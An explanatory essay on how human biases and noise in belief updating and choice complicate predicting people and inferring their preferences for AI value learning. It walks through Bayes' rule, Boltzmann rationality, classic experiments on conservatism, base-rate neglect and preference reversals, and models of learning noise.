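# Human decision errors and the modelling of people for prediction and AI alignment

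## What does it mean to model a person, and what counts as an error?

Modelling a person means writing down a rule that connects her situation, beliefs and wants to what she does. Economists, psychologists and AI researchers use such rules to predict behaviour or to infer wants from it. Inferring wants matters in AI because people find it very hard to spell out everything they want from a machine, and developers would like systems to learn some of it by watching people. But people make mistakes, so what they do doesn't always reflect what they want.

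Ruth is an imaginary but ordinary person. On payday she plans to move $300 into savings, but by the end of the month she has spent it, mostly on meals out, and she regrets it. She did the same in the previous two months.

A bank can forecast Ruth's balance by assuming that she will spend the $300, and it will nearly always be right. It is harder for a budgeting assistant to help her, because her bank statements support two different plans equally well. The assistant could make restaurant bookings quicker, since she evidently likes restaurants, or it could lock the money away on payday.

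*Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (Ho and Griffiths, 2021) distinguishes forward models, which predict a person's actions from her beliefs and goals, from inverse models, which infer her beliefs and goals from her actions. Success at one task does not guarantee success at the other. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) gives the example of someone who smokes every day but wishes to quit. A model could predict the smoking very well and still be wrong about what the smoker values.

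They also worked through a small artificial case in which the same three meals supported opposite conclusions about what an agent wanted. The agent ate at a doughnut shop twice and at a vegetarian café once. A model that didn't account for temptation inferred a preference for doughnuts. It had to attribute part of the pattern to chance, which also made its forecasts vaguer. A model that accounted for the temptation of a nearby treat gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the café. That is only slightly better than even, and it depends on the researchers' assumptions about how temptation works.

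Prediction is the easier task, but one reason to also model what people want is that wants carry over to new situations, while habits may not. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a study of the Danish car market, where taxes on new cars had been among the world's highest for so long that past data showed almost nothing about how buyers would respond to lower ones. The economists estimated what buyers wanted from cars, then computed what those buyers would do under tax rates Denmark had never tried. They could also say whether most Danes would be better off, which a forecast of car sales alone would not show.

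### Four terms

A *reward function* assigns a number to each outcome or action according to how much a person values it. In Rawat and Rust's chess example, a win counts 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. Ruth's reward function might assign 5 to a month in which she saves and 4 to a month of meals out.

A *policy* is a rule that says what an agent does, or with what probability, in each situation: "when a friend rings in the week after payday, go out nine times in ten". (Economists use the word for government measures such as taxes. Here it always means a rule of behaviour.)

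*Bayes' rule* fixes how far a piece of evidence should move a belief. Take the probability of a hypothesis before the evidence came in, multiply it by the probability of seeing that evidence if the hypothesis is true, and divide by the probability of seeing it at all:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

Suppose Ruth thinks a new restaurant is equally likely to be good or bad, and good restaurants fill up on 80% of Fridays and bad ones on 40%. If she sees that it is full on a Friday, her probability that it is good should rise from 1/2 to 0.4/0.6, or 2/3.

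*Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) means inferring a reward function from observed behaviour, as when an observer works out from a driver's routes how much she minds hills. In ordinary reinforcement learning, by contrast, the programmer supplies the reward and the machine finds, by trial and error, a policy that earns a lot of it. IRL also differs from imitation learning, which copies a person's policy without inferring what the person wants. Rawat and Rust report a successful large-scale use of IRL, in which researchers using Google Maps data fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved the quality of route recommendations by 16 to 24%.

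An observer cannot infer what a person wants from her actions without assuming something about how her wants produce those actions. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) points out that the usual assumption is that the person acts at least approximately optimally. Even then, many different reward functions fit the same behaviour. If the person makes errors that the observer has not allowed for, they distort the observer's estimate of what she wants.

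### Bias and noise

Errors come in two kinds, and the difference matters for modelling them. *Bias* is systematic error, in the same direction each time. *Noise* is unsystematic variation in a person's judgements or choices when the situation is the same. In an invented example, Ruth and two friends each spent exactly $500 on restaurants last month, and someone asks each of them on four separate days to estimate how much they spent.

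| Person | Four estimates ($) | Average error (bias) | Spread (noise) | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 440, 460, 440, 460 | −50 | 10 | 2,600 |
| Tom | 440, 560, 460, 540 | 0 | 51 | 2,600 |
| Ines | 390, 510, 410, 490 | −50 | 51 | 5,100 |

The spread is the standard deviation of the four answers. The last column follows from the other two because mean squared error equals bias squared plus noise squared. *Precision in the Face of Noise*, an article that applies the work of the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his co-authors to radiation oncology, gives the same equation.

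Ruth and Tom are equally inaccurate, but Ruth is more predictable. Someone who has heard her four answers can guess $450 for the fifth and expect to miss by about $10. The best guess for Tom is $500, and it will typically miss by about $50. *Assessing judges' use and awareness of cognitive heuristic decision-making* draws the same contrast for courts: noise makes decisions unpredictable, while bias may skew them in a more predictable direction. It adds that two judges who consistently follow different rules will produce scattered verdicts without any randomness. Kahneman and his co-authors count such differences between people as noise, but they are not noise to someone modelling one judge at a time.

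Real people vary when they judge the same thing twice. In *Accuracy and reliability of forensic handwriting comparisons*, 65 handwriting examiners judged some samples a second time after seeing many others. Across 620 pairs of conclusions, they repeated their exact conclusion in 68% and chose the same or an adjacent category in 92%. In 1%, they went from "written by this person" to "not written by this person". When their conclusions changed, it was usually in how sure they were rather than in which answer they favoured. But these were trained specialists doing a narrow task, so we can't infer much from the figures about how consistent people are in everyday choices, such as what Ruth has for dinner.

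*Enriching Psychological Research by Exploring the Source and Nature of Noise* draws on long-standing judgement research to argue that inconsistency, or noise, typically limits the quality of people's judgements more than bias does. The balance differs from person to person, however. *When Cognitive Reflection Leads to Less Overall but More Systematic Judgment Bias* reports that people who did well on a test of reflective thinking made smaller errors on probability problems, but those errors tended to be in the same direction. Less reflective people made bigger errors that partly cancelled out, so their average answer could be closer to the correct one.

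A bias in people's answers does not prove a bias in their reasoning, because random noise can also push answers in one direction. Costello and Watts (2012), in *Surprisingly Rational*, argue that several well-known biases in probability judgement come from people who reason correctly but make random slips along the way. Suppose a person judges how common something is by going through 100 remembered cases, and misreads one case in ten at random. If the true count is 5, on average she will miss 0.5 of the 5 and wrongly count 9.5 of the other 95, which gives 14. When something is rare, nearly all the misreadings push the count up.

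### An error by what standard?

We can call each entry in the table an error only because we know the true figure was $500. The facts are the simplest standard, and an observer can apply them without knowing what the person wants.

Checking people's conclusions against the facts is not always a good test of their reasoning, though. Someone who sees a fair coin land heads seven times in ten and concludes that it probably favours heads is wrong, but she may have used her evidence well. Psychologists therefore often compare people's conclusions with those an ideal reasoner would draw from the same observations. In *Two Determinants of Dynamic Adaptive Learning for Magnitudes and Probabilities*, participants all saw the same sequences, and their average estimates came close to the ideal reasoner's.

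Another test is whether a person's beliefs are logically consistent, which we can check without knowing any facts about the world. If Ruth is 60% sure that it will rain tomorrow and also 60% sure that it won't, she should be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains and 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it stays dry. She would then spend $1.20 and receive $1, whatever the weather. We can tell that something is wrong with her beliefs, but not which of them to correct.

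When Ruth regrets her spending, she judges it against her own goals. An observer who tries to use the same standard runs into a circle, because to call the spending a mistake he must already know that she preferred saving to eating out, which is what he hoped to learn from her behaviour. Her regret is some evidence of that preference, but people also regret things they would do again, and it is not obvious that her preferences when she plans on payday have more authority than her preferences while she is enjoying dinner.

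What counts as an error also depends on how much thinking we expect of people. Ho and Griffiths describe resource rationality, which assesses people by how well they use limited time and attention, not by whether they find the best possible action. For example, concentrating on the extreme outcomes of a gamble biases a person's estimate of its worth, but it also makes the estimate less variable when she can consider only a few outcomes. This is a mistake by the standard of unlimited calculation, but it may be sensible given her limited time and attention.

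### The noisy-rational model

Most work on inferring wants steps around these difficulties with one formula. The *noisy-rational model*, also called Boltzmann rationality, assumes that a person chooses better options more often, with probability

P(a) ∝ exp(β × value of a)

where ∝ means "in proportion to". To get actual probabilities, compute exp(β × value) for each option and divide by the total. The number β (beta) sets how reliably the person picks what she values more.

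Ruth's reward function gave 5 to saving and 4 to meals out, a difference of 1. With two options, the formula reduces to 1/(1 + exp(−β × difference)). At β = 0 she saves with probability 0.50, so her values have no effect on what she does. The probability is 0.73 at β = 1 and 0.95 at β = 3, and it approaches 1 as β grows. Only the product of β and the difference affects the probability, so a careless person with strong preferences can make the same choices as a careful person with mild ones.

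*LESS is More* (2020), a paper on robots that predict human movement, traces the formula to the mathematical psychologist Duncan Luce, who proposed that people choose each option with a probability proportional to its desirability. If desirability grows exponentially with reward, the result is the noisy-rational model. The paper also discusses an awkward consequence of the formula, called the duplicates problem. Suppose Ruth is indifferent between staying in and going to an Italian restaurant, so she goes out half the time. If an identical restaurant opens next door to the first, the formula gives each of the three options a probability of one third. Her predicted chance of eating out rises to two thirds, although nothing she cares about has changed.

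Researchers also disagree about what the randomness represents. According to Rawat and Rust, economists usually assume that the person always takes her best option, but for reasons the observer cannot fully see, such as a friend's birthday or an empty fridge. Some IRL researchers treat the randomness as mistakes in optimising. Both interpretations give the same probabilities for a single choice, so we cannot tell from a good fit to the data whether Ruth erred at all.

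The model is still in daily use. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) describes it as the standard account of human choice in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train an AI model on a reward learned from people's ratings or comparisons. A major limitation is that it can represent noise in people's choices but not bias, because at any β above zero it assumes that a person chooses the option she values more more often than the alternative. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) objects more generally that noisy rationality cannot account for all the ways people fail to act optimally.

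Suppose an observer starts with even odds on whether saving or meals out is worth 1 more to Ruth, and that β = 1. Each month of spending is then 0.73/0.27, or about 2.7, times as likely if she prefers meals out. By Bayes' rule, three such months multiply the odds that she prefers meals out by about 20, so the observer becomes 95% sure that she does. If Ruth is right on payday about what she wants, he is wrong even though he updated correctly, and further months of the same behaviour will make him more confident in the wrong answer.

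### From single errors to a claim about modelling

The argument sometimes made that people are too irrational to model combines three claims that need separate evidence: people make errors, those errors lead to more errors, and neither forecasters nor AI systems can ultimately make sense of people.

The least controversial claim is that people make errors, but it is vague until someone specifies what standard defines an error, how often people make errors, and whether those errors tend to go in the same direction.

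The claim that the errors build up is much stronger, and it does not follow from the noisy-rational model. The only error in that model is *choice noise*, a random slip in picking an option, which leaves the person's estimates of value unchanged. Ruth could slip this month and start the next exactly as before. For errors to accumulate, they have to affect later choices. This might happen through a mistake in *updating*, the step in which she changes a belief or an estimate of value in response to new evidence. It might also happen through a *feedback loop*, in which her choices affect the evidence, habits or preferences behind her later choices. For example, if she never cooks because she thinks she cooks badly, she will never learn whether she is wrong.

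The last claim is that all this prevents prediction, the inference of preferences, or both. Ruth's steady overspending is easy to predict but misleading about what she wants. Noise can make individual choices hard to predict while leaving preferences easy to infer. If a person follows the formula with β = 1 and a difference of 1, even a perfect forecaster will mispredict about 27 of every 100 choices. But about 73 of those choices will favour the same option, which leaves hardly any doubt that she values it more.

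## What systematic errors do people make when they update beliefs and choose?

In the 1960s psychologists used bags of poker chips to study how people revise their beliefs, because Bayes' rule then gives the correct answer. One bag holds 700 red chips and 300 blue, and the other holds 300 red and 700 blue. The experimenter picks a bag at random and draws 12 chips, putting each one back before drawing the next. He gets 8 reds and 4 blues, and participants estimate the probability that he picked the mostly red bag.

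Each red chip multiplies the odds in favour of the red bag by 7/3, and each blue chip multiplies them by 3/7. The 4 blues cancel 4 of the reds, leaving odds of (7/3)⁴, or about 30 to 1, so the correct answer is about 0.97. Most people say about 0.7, which would be right after a single red chip. The psychologist Ward Edwards (1968), in *Conservatism in human information processing*, called this conservatism. People's opinions change in the right direction and in an orderly way, but not by enough. As a first approximation, he wrote, it takes two to five observations to move people as far as one observation should.

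Edwards thought people understood the evidence from each chip well enough but made errors when they combined the chips. *Conservatism in a simple probability inference task* (Phillips and Edwards, 1966) reported three experiments in which conservatism stayed constant as the amount of data increased but shrank when each piece of data carried less information.

### Underreaction and base-rate neglect

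In the 1970s Kahneman and Amos Tversky found what looked like the opposite mistake. In one of their problems, a cab is involved in a hit-and-run at night. In that city 85% of cabs are Green and 15% are Blue. A witness says the cab was Blue, and tests show that she gets the colour right 80% of the time in such conditions. The odds that the cab was Blue are 15/85 × 80/20, or 12 to 17, so the probability is 41%. The typical answer was 80%, which is the witness's accuracy. People gave her report too much weight because they ignored how rare Blue cabs are. Psychologists call this *base-rate neglect*. The base rate is how common something is before any evidence about the particular case.

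One equation, which the economist David Grether introduced in 1980, can represent both mistakes:

ln(posterior odds) = d × ln(prior odds) + c × ln(likelihood ratio)

The prior odds are the odds of the hypothesis before the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds after it. The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Researchers ask people many questions with different base rates and evidence, then use regression to estimate the weight people give to the evidence (c) and to the base rate (d). They usually add a constant to capture any general lean towards one answer. Bayes' rule sets both weights at 1, so c below 1 means the person gives too little weight to the evidence, and d below 1 means too little weight to the base rate.

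In Edwards's problem, an answer of 0.7 corresponds to c = 0.25. The two bags were equally likely at the start, so the logarithm of the prior odds is zero and d has no effect. His experiment therefore could not have detected base-rate neglect.

The table applies four pairs of weights to the cab problem, and to a variant in which the witness says the cab was Green.

| Weights | Probability of Blue after "Blue" | Probability of Green after "Green" |
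|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule (d = 1, c = 1) | 41% | 96% |
| Base rate ignored (d = 0, c = 1) | 80% | 80% |
| Evidence at half weight (d = 1, c = 0.5) | 26% | 92% |
| Both at half weight (d = 0.5, c = 0.5) | 46% | 83% |

Someone who gives half weight to both the base rate and the witness gets the original problem nearly right, because her two errors almost cancel. In the variant, she starts with a base rate of 85% Green, hears a fairly reliable witness agree, and is then only 83% sure. So the same weights can produce overreaction, underreaction or a move in the wrong direction, depending on how the evidence compares with the base rate. Daniel Benjamin's 2019 review, *Errors in Probabilistic Reasoning and Judgment Biases*, concludes from decades of such experiments that people typically give too little weight to both base rates and evidence.

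### Weak evidence and strong evidence

Benjamin also described underreaction as by far the dominant direction of error when people draw inferences from evidence. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, noticed that the data behind that conclusion left out weaker evidence. Benjamin's review lists more than 500 bag-of-chips experimental conditions from 21 papers, and in all of them the evidence was at least as strong as a chip from a bag that is 60% one colour.

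An experiment with playing cards filled this gap. A computer picked a green deck or a purple deck with equal probability, and 500 people recruited online were told how many diamonds and spades each deck held. The mix ranged from almost even to about 95% one suit. People saw one card from the chosen deck and said how likely each deck was. They reacted too little to strong evidence, as in the older experiments, but too much to weak evidence. The change from overreaction to underreaction came at a card that should move someone from 50% to 64%. When the evidence was very weak, people answered as if it were about twice as strong as it was.

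If we measure the strength of a card by the logarithm of its likelihood ratio, the fitted curve is

perceived strength = 0.88 × (true strength)^0.76

On this curve, a card that should move someone's belief to 95% moves it to 88%, and one that should move it to 52.5% moves it to about 53.8%. The second error is small, but much of the news people see each day is weak evidence, so overreacting to it can make their beliefs swing more than they should.

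The curve also bears on Edwards's diagnosis. A single chip from a bag that is 70% red lies close to the crossover, and the curve predicts an answer of 69%, so people seem to understand one chip. Even if they treated the whole sample of 12 as one strong piece of evidence, the curve would predict an answer of about 90%. They actually answered 70%, so most of the shortfall seems to come from combining the chips. Augenblick and colleagues similarly found that people updated less on three cards than on one card that should have moved them equally far. But everyone answered the three-card questions later, so they may just have grown more cautious.

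Their explanation is that people know which way the evidence points but are unsure how strong it is, so they judge its strength to be closer to what they are used to. Consistent with this, people who scored full marks on a short test of reflective thinking made smaller errors with both weak and strong evidence than people who scored zero, and errors shrank over the 12 rounds. The errors also affected what people were willing to pay for. When participants could buy cards before guessing, most bought at least one that was too weak to be worth its price, and 81% bought fewer than they should have when the cards were strong.

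Experiments with cards may not tell us much about people with real money at stake, so researchers also looked at betting and financial markets. Nobody knows the correct belief at each moment of a football match, but overreaction can be detected without knowing it. If someone updates by Bayes' rule, the squared changes in her belief must on average add up to the fall in her uncertainty, measured as p(1 − p), where p is the probability she gives to an outcome. If she goes from 50% to 70% and back to 50%, her squared changes add up to 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08, but she is no less uncertain than before. This can happen once to someone who updates correctly, but if it keeps happening, she is overreacting to the news.

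By this test, prices for more than 20,000 sporting events, and for options on the S&P 500 share index, moved too much when the outcome was far off and each piece of news was less informative. They tended to move too little near the end, when news was more informative. This is weaker evidence than the card experiment, since prices reflect traders' attitudes to risk as well as their beliefs, and the time remaining is only a rough guide to how informative the news is. But the two kinds of evidence have different weaknesses and support the same conclusion. The published version (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2025) also tests the idea in a more naturalistic experiment.

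People's errors depend on the question they are asked as well as on the strength of the evidence. In *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating*, Fan, Liang and Peng (2022) found that people given the same information reacted too little when they had to say which underlying state had produced the signals, but too much when they had to forecast future outcomes. A later working paper, *Biases in Belief Updating Within and Across Domains*, attributes errors like these to limited attention. On this account, people start from what experience has led them to expect and adjust only partly for features of the situation that should change how far they update. Neglecting one such feature produces the pattern with weak and strong signals, while neglecting several can break it. So we can't correct everyone's beliefs by the same factor, although the errors are regular enough to study.

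### Do corrections backfire?

If people often became more confident in a belief when they saw evidence against it, small weights would be the wrong description of them, because c would have to be negative. *When Corrections Fail* (Nyhan and Reifler, 2010) reported that when some American conservatives read a correction saying that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction at the time of the US invasion, they became more convinced that it did. Many people used this *backfire effect* to argue that facts are useless against political beliefs.

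Later researchers have mostly failed to find the backfire effect. In *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, Wood and Porter (2019) tested 52 issues on more than 10,100 people. They chose divisive topics, where backfire would be expected, and found no correction that triggered it. Swire-Thompson, DeGutis and Lazer (2020) reviewed the research in *Searching for the Backfire Effect* and concluded that the effect is not robust. They suggested that unreliable survey questions may account for some reported cases, because answers that vary a lot even without a correction will sometimes move in the wrong direction after one.

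Nyhan himself now agrees, writing in a 2021 review that corrections usually make beliefs at least somewhat more accurate, but that the improvement often fades or is outweighed by what politicians and the media say. There is therefore much better evidence that people update too little, or don't keep the update, than that they update in the wrong direction.

### Reversing a preference

Mistaken choices are harder to demonstrate than mistaken beliefs, because no fact determines how much someone should like a gamble. Psychologists therefore look for choices that contradict each other.

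Lichtenstein and Slovic (1972), in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, found a contradiction of this kind among gamblers playing with their own money in a Las Vegas casino. In one pair of bets, the safer bet had 10 chances in 12 of winning 9 chips and otherwise lost 3. The long shot had 3 chances in 12 of winning 91 chips and otherwise lost 21. Both were worth 7 chips on average. Players first chose between the two bets in each pair. Later they saw each bet alone and named the lowest price at which they would sell it, under rules that made it costly to name a false price.

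Players chose the safer bet in 229 of 484 usable pairs, but in 185 of those 229 (81%) they then put a higher price on the long shot. They contradicted themselves in the opposite direction, choosing the long shot but putting a higher price on the safer bet, in only 25 of the other 255 pairs (10%).

Lichtenstein and Slovic proposed that a person pricing a bet starts from the amount she could win and adjusts downwards for the bet's other features, but not far enough. The prize influences her less when she chooses between two bets. They also ruled out the possibility that players named high prices because they thought it gave them an advantage, or because they wanted to keep their bets and play them. To do this, they offered bets that lost money on average, for which either motive would have worked against the predicted contradiction. The contradiction still appeared in 76% of the relevant cases,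 although the researchers had to leave out about a third of the pairs, mostly because players had put a positive price on one bet and a negative price on the other.

The researchers argued that no reasonable rate of random error would produce these reversals, but they couldn't measure how much players' answers varied because they didn't ask players to repeat them. In 1979, the economists Grether and Plott ran experiments designed to discredit the finding, but reproduced it.

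### Going round in circles

Preferences can also contradict each other across three or more options. If someone prefers A to B and B to C, but C to A, her preferences are *intransitive*, and no set of values for the three options can represent them.

Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, used five gambles in which the chance of winning rose in steps from 7/24 to 11/24 while the prize fell in 25-cent steps from $5 to $4. He showed each chance as a shaded slice of a disc, so that neighbouring chances were hard to tell apart. Someone who ignores small differences in chance will pick the larger prize whenever she compares neighbouring gambles. When she compares the first gamble with the last, she can see that the chances differ and may pick the last, in which case her choices form a cycle.

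Tversky first tested 18 students and picked out 8 who seemed inclined to choose intransitively. He then gave them each pair 20 times, and 6 of the 8 showed the pattern. This shows that some people can choose this way, but not that it is common. It may not even show that anyone's preferences were intransitive at any one moment. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, point out that if a person's ranking is consistent each time but varies between occasions, the choices they make most often can still form a circle, just as majority votes can when every voter has a consistent ranking. In their own experiments, a mixture of consistent rankings fitted nearly everyone's choices. Since that mixture is a kind of noise, the case for intransitivity as a systematic error is much weaker than the case for preference reversals.

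### Present bias

Ruth's savings plan fails in a different way, because she changes her mind as the temptation gets closer. *Present bias* means giving more weight to what happens now than to anything later. In the simplest version, economists multiply the value of everything later by a number b below 1.

On payday, both the meals and the savings are in the future, so b multiplies both values, and Ruth prefers the savings, worth 5, to the meals, worth 4. On the night, the meals still count for 4 but the savings count for only 5b, so she goes out if b is below 0.8.

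Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2015), in *Working over Time*, measured the present-bias parameter b for unpleasant work. Students at Berkeley divided tedious tasks, such as transcribing blurred Greek letters, between two dates. When the first date arrived, they could divide the work again. They had planned about 9% more work for that day than they now wanted to do, and the estimate of b was about 0.90. When similar students divided money between dates, the estimate was about 0.97, which is hardly any present bias. One likely reason is that people don't necessarily spend money on the day they receive it.

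An effect this size would not explain Ruth's spending. At b = 0.90, her savings would still count for 4.5 on the night, and she would stay at home. Either she is more present-biased than the average student or she likes eating out more than I have assumed.

The researchers also offered students a way to commit to their earlier plans, and 59% took it when it was free. This is some evidence that these students saw their later choices as a problem, although few would pay much for the commitment.

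### Constructed preferences

Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* (1995) argues that people often have no ready-made preference to report, so they put one together when asked, in a way that depends on the question. This is a more radical explanation of preference reversals than the other possibility, that people have settled preferences but could be reporting them badly.

An experiment by Amos Tversky, Shmuel Sattath and Paul Slovic (1988) illustrates how people's preferences can depend on the way they are asked. One road-safety programme would bring deaths down to 500 a year and cost $55 million, and another would bring them down to 570 and cost $12 million. When people chose between them, 67% took the programme that saved more lives. Other people saw the same programmes with one of the costs missing, and filled in the figure that would make the two equally attractive. Only 4% of them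 gave a figure that implied a preference for the programme that saved more lives. People seem to choose by whatever matters most, in this case lives, but to trade lives off against cost when they have to produce a number.

On Slovic's view, there may be no true preference behind these answers, but that doesn't mean people would say just anything. In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) asked students whether they would buy various products for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number, then asked for the most they would pay. Students with the highest numbers offered an average of $56 for a cordless keyboard, and those with the lowest offered $16. Yet more than 95% of students valued the keyboard above a trackball. The arbitrary number changed how much students would pay but had little effect on which product they valued more.

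Later experiments have found much weaker effects of this kind with ordinary goods, so a gap this large is probably unusual. Slovic's thesis is most convincing for comparisons people rarely make, such as pricing a long-shot bet, weighing deaths against public money or rating two AI-written answers. It is much less convincing for familiar choices, such as between coffee and tea.

### Are these errors a good use of limited thinking?

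Resource rationality, the standard that allows for limited time and attention, offers a more sympathetic account of these errors. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-Rational Analysis*, put it as a formula:

best strategy = the one with the highest (expected value of the resulting decision − cost of the thinking)

In an analysis of this kind, researchers start with the problem a person faces and the operations the person's mind can perform. They work out the best strategy, given the time and effort those operations take, and compare it with what people do. If the two differ, the researchers revise their assumptions and try again.

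Suppose Lichtenstein and Slovic's gamblers priced a bet by starting from the prize and adjusting their estimate in small steps. The first few steps would correct most of the error, and later ones less. A gambler should stop when the gain in accuracy from another step is no longer worth the time, and her estimate will then still lean towards the prize. On this account, the bias should grow when time is more valuable and shrink when accuracy is more valuable. Lieder et al. (2018) reported both effects.

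The circular choices Tversky found fit the account quite well too. Ignoring a small difference in the chance of winning saves effort, and in his gambles picking the worse of two neighbouring gambles cost at most 13 cents on average. Overreaction to weak signals has a similar explanation. If you can't tell exactly how strong a piece of evidence is, shifting your estimate towards the usual strength will reduce your average error, even though it biases your estimates for very weak and very strong evidence.

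But if an error is a way of saving effort, people should make it less often when more is at stake. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues tested this in *Cognitive Biases: Mistakes or Missing Stakes?* (2023) with 1,236 students in Nairobi, some of whom could win more than a month's income. Very high stakes made the students spend about 40% longer on the problems but improved their answers only slightly or not at all. Base-rate neglect was among the errors that persisted.

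A defender of resource rationality can reply that these students had no better method available, however hard they tried. That may well be true, but the theory would then fit both errors that shrink when the stakes go up and errors that don't. Researchers can make almost any behaviour look optimal if they choose their assumptions about people's goals, available strategies and mental effort after seeing the data. The theory is informative only if something else fixes those assumptions, such as a separate measurement of how much effort thinking takes, or if it makes a prediction about new behaviour that could easily turn out wrong.

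Gabaix and Laibson did make such a prediction about present bias, in *Myopia and Discounting* (2017). They showed that a perfectly patient person could look impatient if she could foresee the future only imprecisely, because she would sensibly give less weight to her vague guesses about it. Her choices would reverse as events came closer, much as Ruth's do. But she would not want to commit herself in advance, because she would have better information on the night than on payday. That 59% of Berkeley students accepted a binding commitment is hard to reconcile with this, so poor foresight is unlikely to be the whole explanation for many of them.

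## Do noise and feedback make a person's errors build up over time?

The errors described so far each affect a single answer. They can build up only if they carry over from one judgement to the next, as when Ruth misremembers how good a restaurant was and bases her next judgement of it on that memory.

Psychologists often describe this kind of learning with one rule:

Q(t+1) = Q(t) + a(r − Q(t)) + e

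Q(t) is Ruth's estimate of how good a meal at the restaurant will be, and r is how good the next meal turns out to be. The *learning rate*, a, is the fraction of the gap between them that she closes. If she expects 60 points, gets a meal worth 80 and has a learning rate of 0.3, her estimate should rise to 66. The last term, e, is a random error in this step that averages zero. If e is 5 this time, her estimate becomes 71, and she updates from there after the next meal.

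This is *learning noise*. Choice noise doesn't appear in the rule because it only arises when she uses her estimates to decide where to eat.

### Why forgetting keeps the error within bounds

We can rearrange the rule to see how long a slip lasts:

Q(t+1) = (1 − a)Q(t) + ar + e

At a learning rate of 0.3, 70% of an old slip survives each update. Ruth's 5-point slip shrinks to 3.5 points after one more meal and to less than 1 point after five. Meanwhile she makes new slips. If the meals and the slips are independent of each other and of her current estimate, their variances add:

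new variance = (1 − a)² × old variance + a² var(r) + var(e)

In the long run the variance, V, stops changing, so V is on both sides of the equation. Since 1 − (1 − a)² = a(2 − a), this gives

V = (a² var(r) + var(e)) / (a(2 − a))

Suppose the quality of the meals has a standard deviation (SD) of 10 points. Without learning noise, V = 9/0.51, so the SD of Ruth's estimate is about 4.2 points. Learning noise with an SD of 3 points doubles the numerator and raises the SD of her estimate by about 40%, to about 5.9 points. The SD then stays at that level, however many more meals she eats.

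| Learning rate | SD of the estimate without learning noise | SD with learning noise of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.7 | 21.3 |
| 0.1 | 2.3 | 7.3 |
| 0.3 | 4.2 | 5.9 |
| 0.6 | 6.5 | 7.3 |

If the restaurant never changes, a learner without noise should use a very low learning rate, because that averages over more meals. A noisy learner does best with a higher rate, about 0.26 with these numbers, because at a very low rate her old slips hardly fade.

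The extreme case is someone who remembers every meal and keeps a running average, so that the hundredth meal moves her estimate by only a hundredth of the gap between the two. Without learning noise, her estimate would have an SD of 1 point after 100 meals. With it, the SD is about 17 points after 100 meals and 35 after 400, and it keeps growing without limit. This assumes that the noise stays the same size as her updates get smaller. If it shrinks in proportion to them, her errors don't build up.

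People do seem to forget in roughly the way that keeps errors from building up. *Resource-rational account of sequential effects in human prediction* shows that if precise beliefs take effort to hold, the best compromise gives the prior and the new evidence the same reduced weight. In Grether's equation, this means that c and d are equal and below 1. Since today's posterior is tomorrow's prior, old evidence loses weight again at every step. With weights of 0.9, an observation from ten steps ago counts for only about a third as much as the latest one. So giving too little weight to the base rate, which looks like an error in a single problem, also stops old mistakes from accumulating. However, people might forget for other reasons, such as thinking that the world keeps changing, which would lead them to discount old evidence in nearly the same way.

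### Is the noise really in the updating?

In *Computational Precision of Mental Inference as Critical Source of Human Choice Suboptimality*, Drugowitsch, Wyart and colleagues (2016) studied where people's random errors come from. They showed participants between 2 and 16 tilted patterns, at about three a second. The patterns were like cards from one of two or three decks, each favouring a different tilt, and participants had to say which deck the cards came from.

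The variance in people's choices grew with the number of cards they saw, as it would if they made a small error with every card. If they had slipped only when picking their answer, their choices would have been equally noisy after 2 cards and after 16. In a fitted model with errors in seeing, combining and responding, combining accounted for 89% of the variability in one experiment and 96% in another.

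The researchers also checked that participants could see the cards clearly. On some trials, a tone signalled that participants should judge only the last card. They could tell its tilt to within about 2.4 degrees. For poor eyesight to explain their mistakes with whole sequences, they would have had to misjudge tilts by about 21 degrees.

In a third experiment, participants saw every sequence twice without being told, which let the researchers separate bias from noise. About a third of the departure from ideal answers was bias, including a tendency to give recent cards too much weight. The other two thirds was noise, which limits how well anyone can predict these choices.

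Even so, participants became more accurate as they saw more cards. The total evidence for the right deck grows in proportion to the number of cards, while the standard deviation of the accumulated noise grows only with its square root. Sixteen cards provide eight times as much evidence as two, but less than three times as much noise. An error can therefore build up in absolute terms while the person's answers become more accurate.

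Those sequences lasted only a few seconds, and participants started afresh after each one. *Computational Noise in Reward-Guided Learning Drives Behavioral Variability in Volatile Environments* (Findling, Skvortsova and colleagues, 2019) looked for learning noise that carries over from one choice to the next. Participants repeatedly chose between two options whose payoffs drifted over time. They often picked the option that a noise-free learner would have rated lower. Psychologists usually put such choices down to curiosity or choice noise, but the researchers found that learning noise explained more than half of them. Learning noise still affected choices when participants saw both options' payoffs every time and so had nothing to gain from trying the worse one.

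*Noise in Cognition* (Sanborn, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reviews other evidence from choices between gambles. When people face the same choice again, they reverse it about a quarter of the time if the two gambles are worth about the same, but only about 2 to 5% of the time if one is clearly better on every count. If people were just pressing the wrong button, reversals would be equally common in both cases. The pattern is easier to explain if people work out the value of each gamble slightly differently each time.

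Learning noise should produce mistakes in runs, because a wrong estimate lasts for several choices. But runs of mistakes don't prove that there is learning noise, since people also lose concentration for a while. *Dynamic noise estimation* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) models a person as switching between paying attention and choosing at random. This model fitted significantly better than one with constant choice noise in two of four datasets. The improvement was tiny for most people but large for a few. A researcher who ignores these lapses will think that such people are always somewhat careless, when they are usually careful and occasionally not paying attention at all.

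### People who don't notice their own noise

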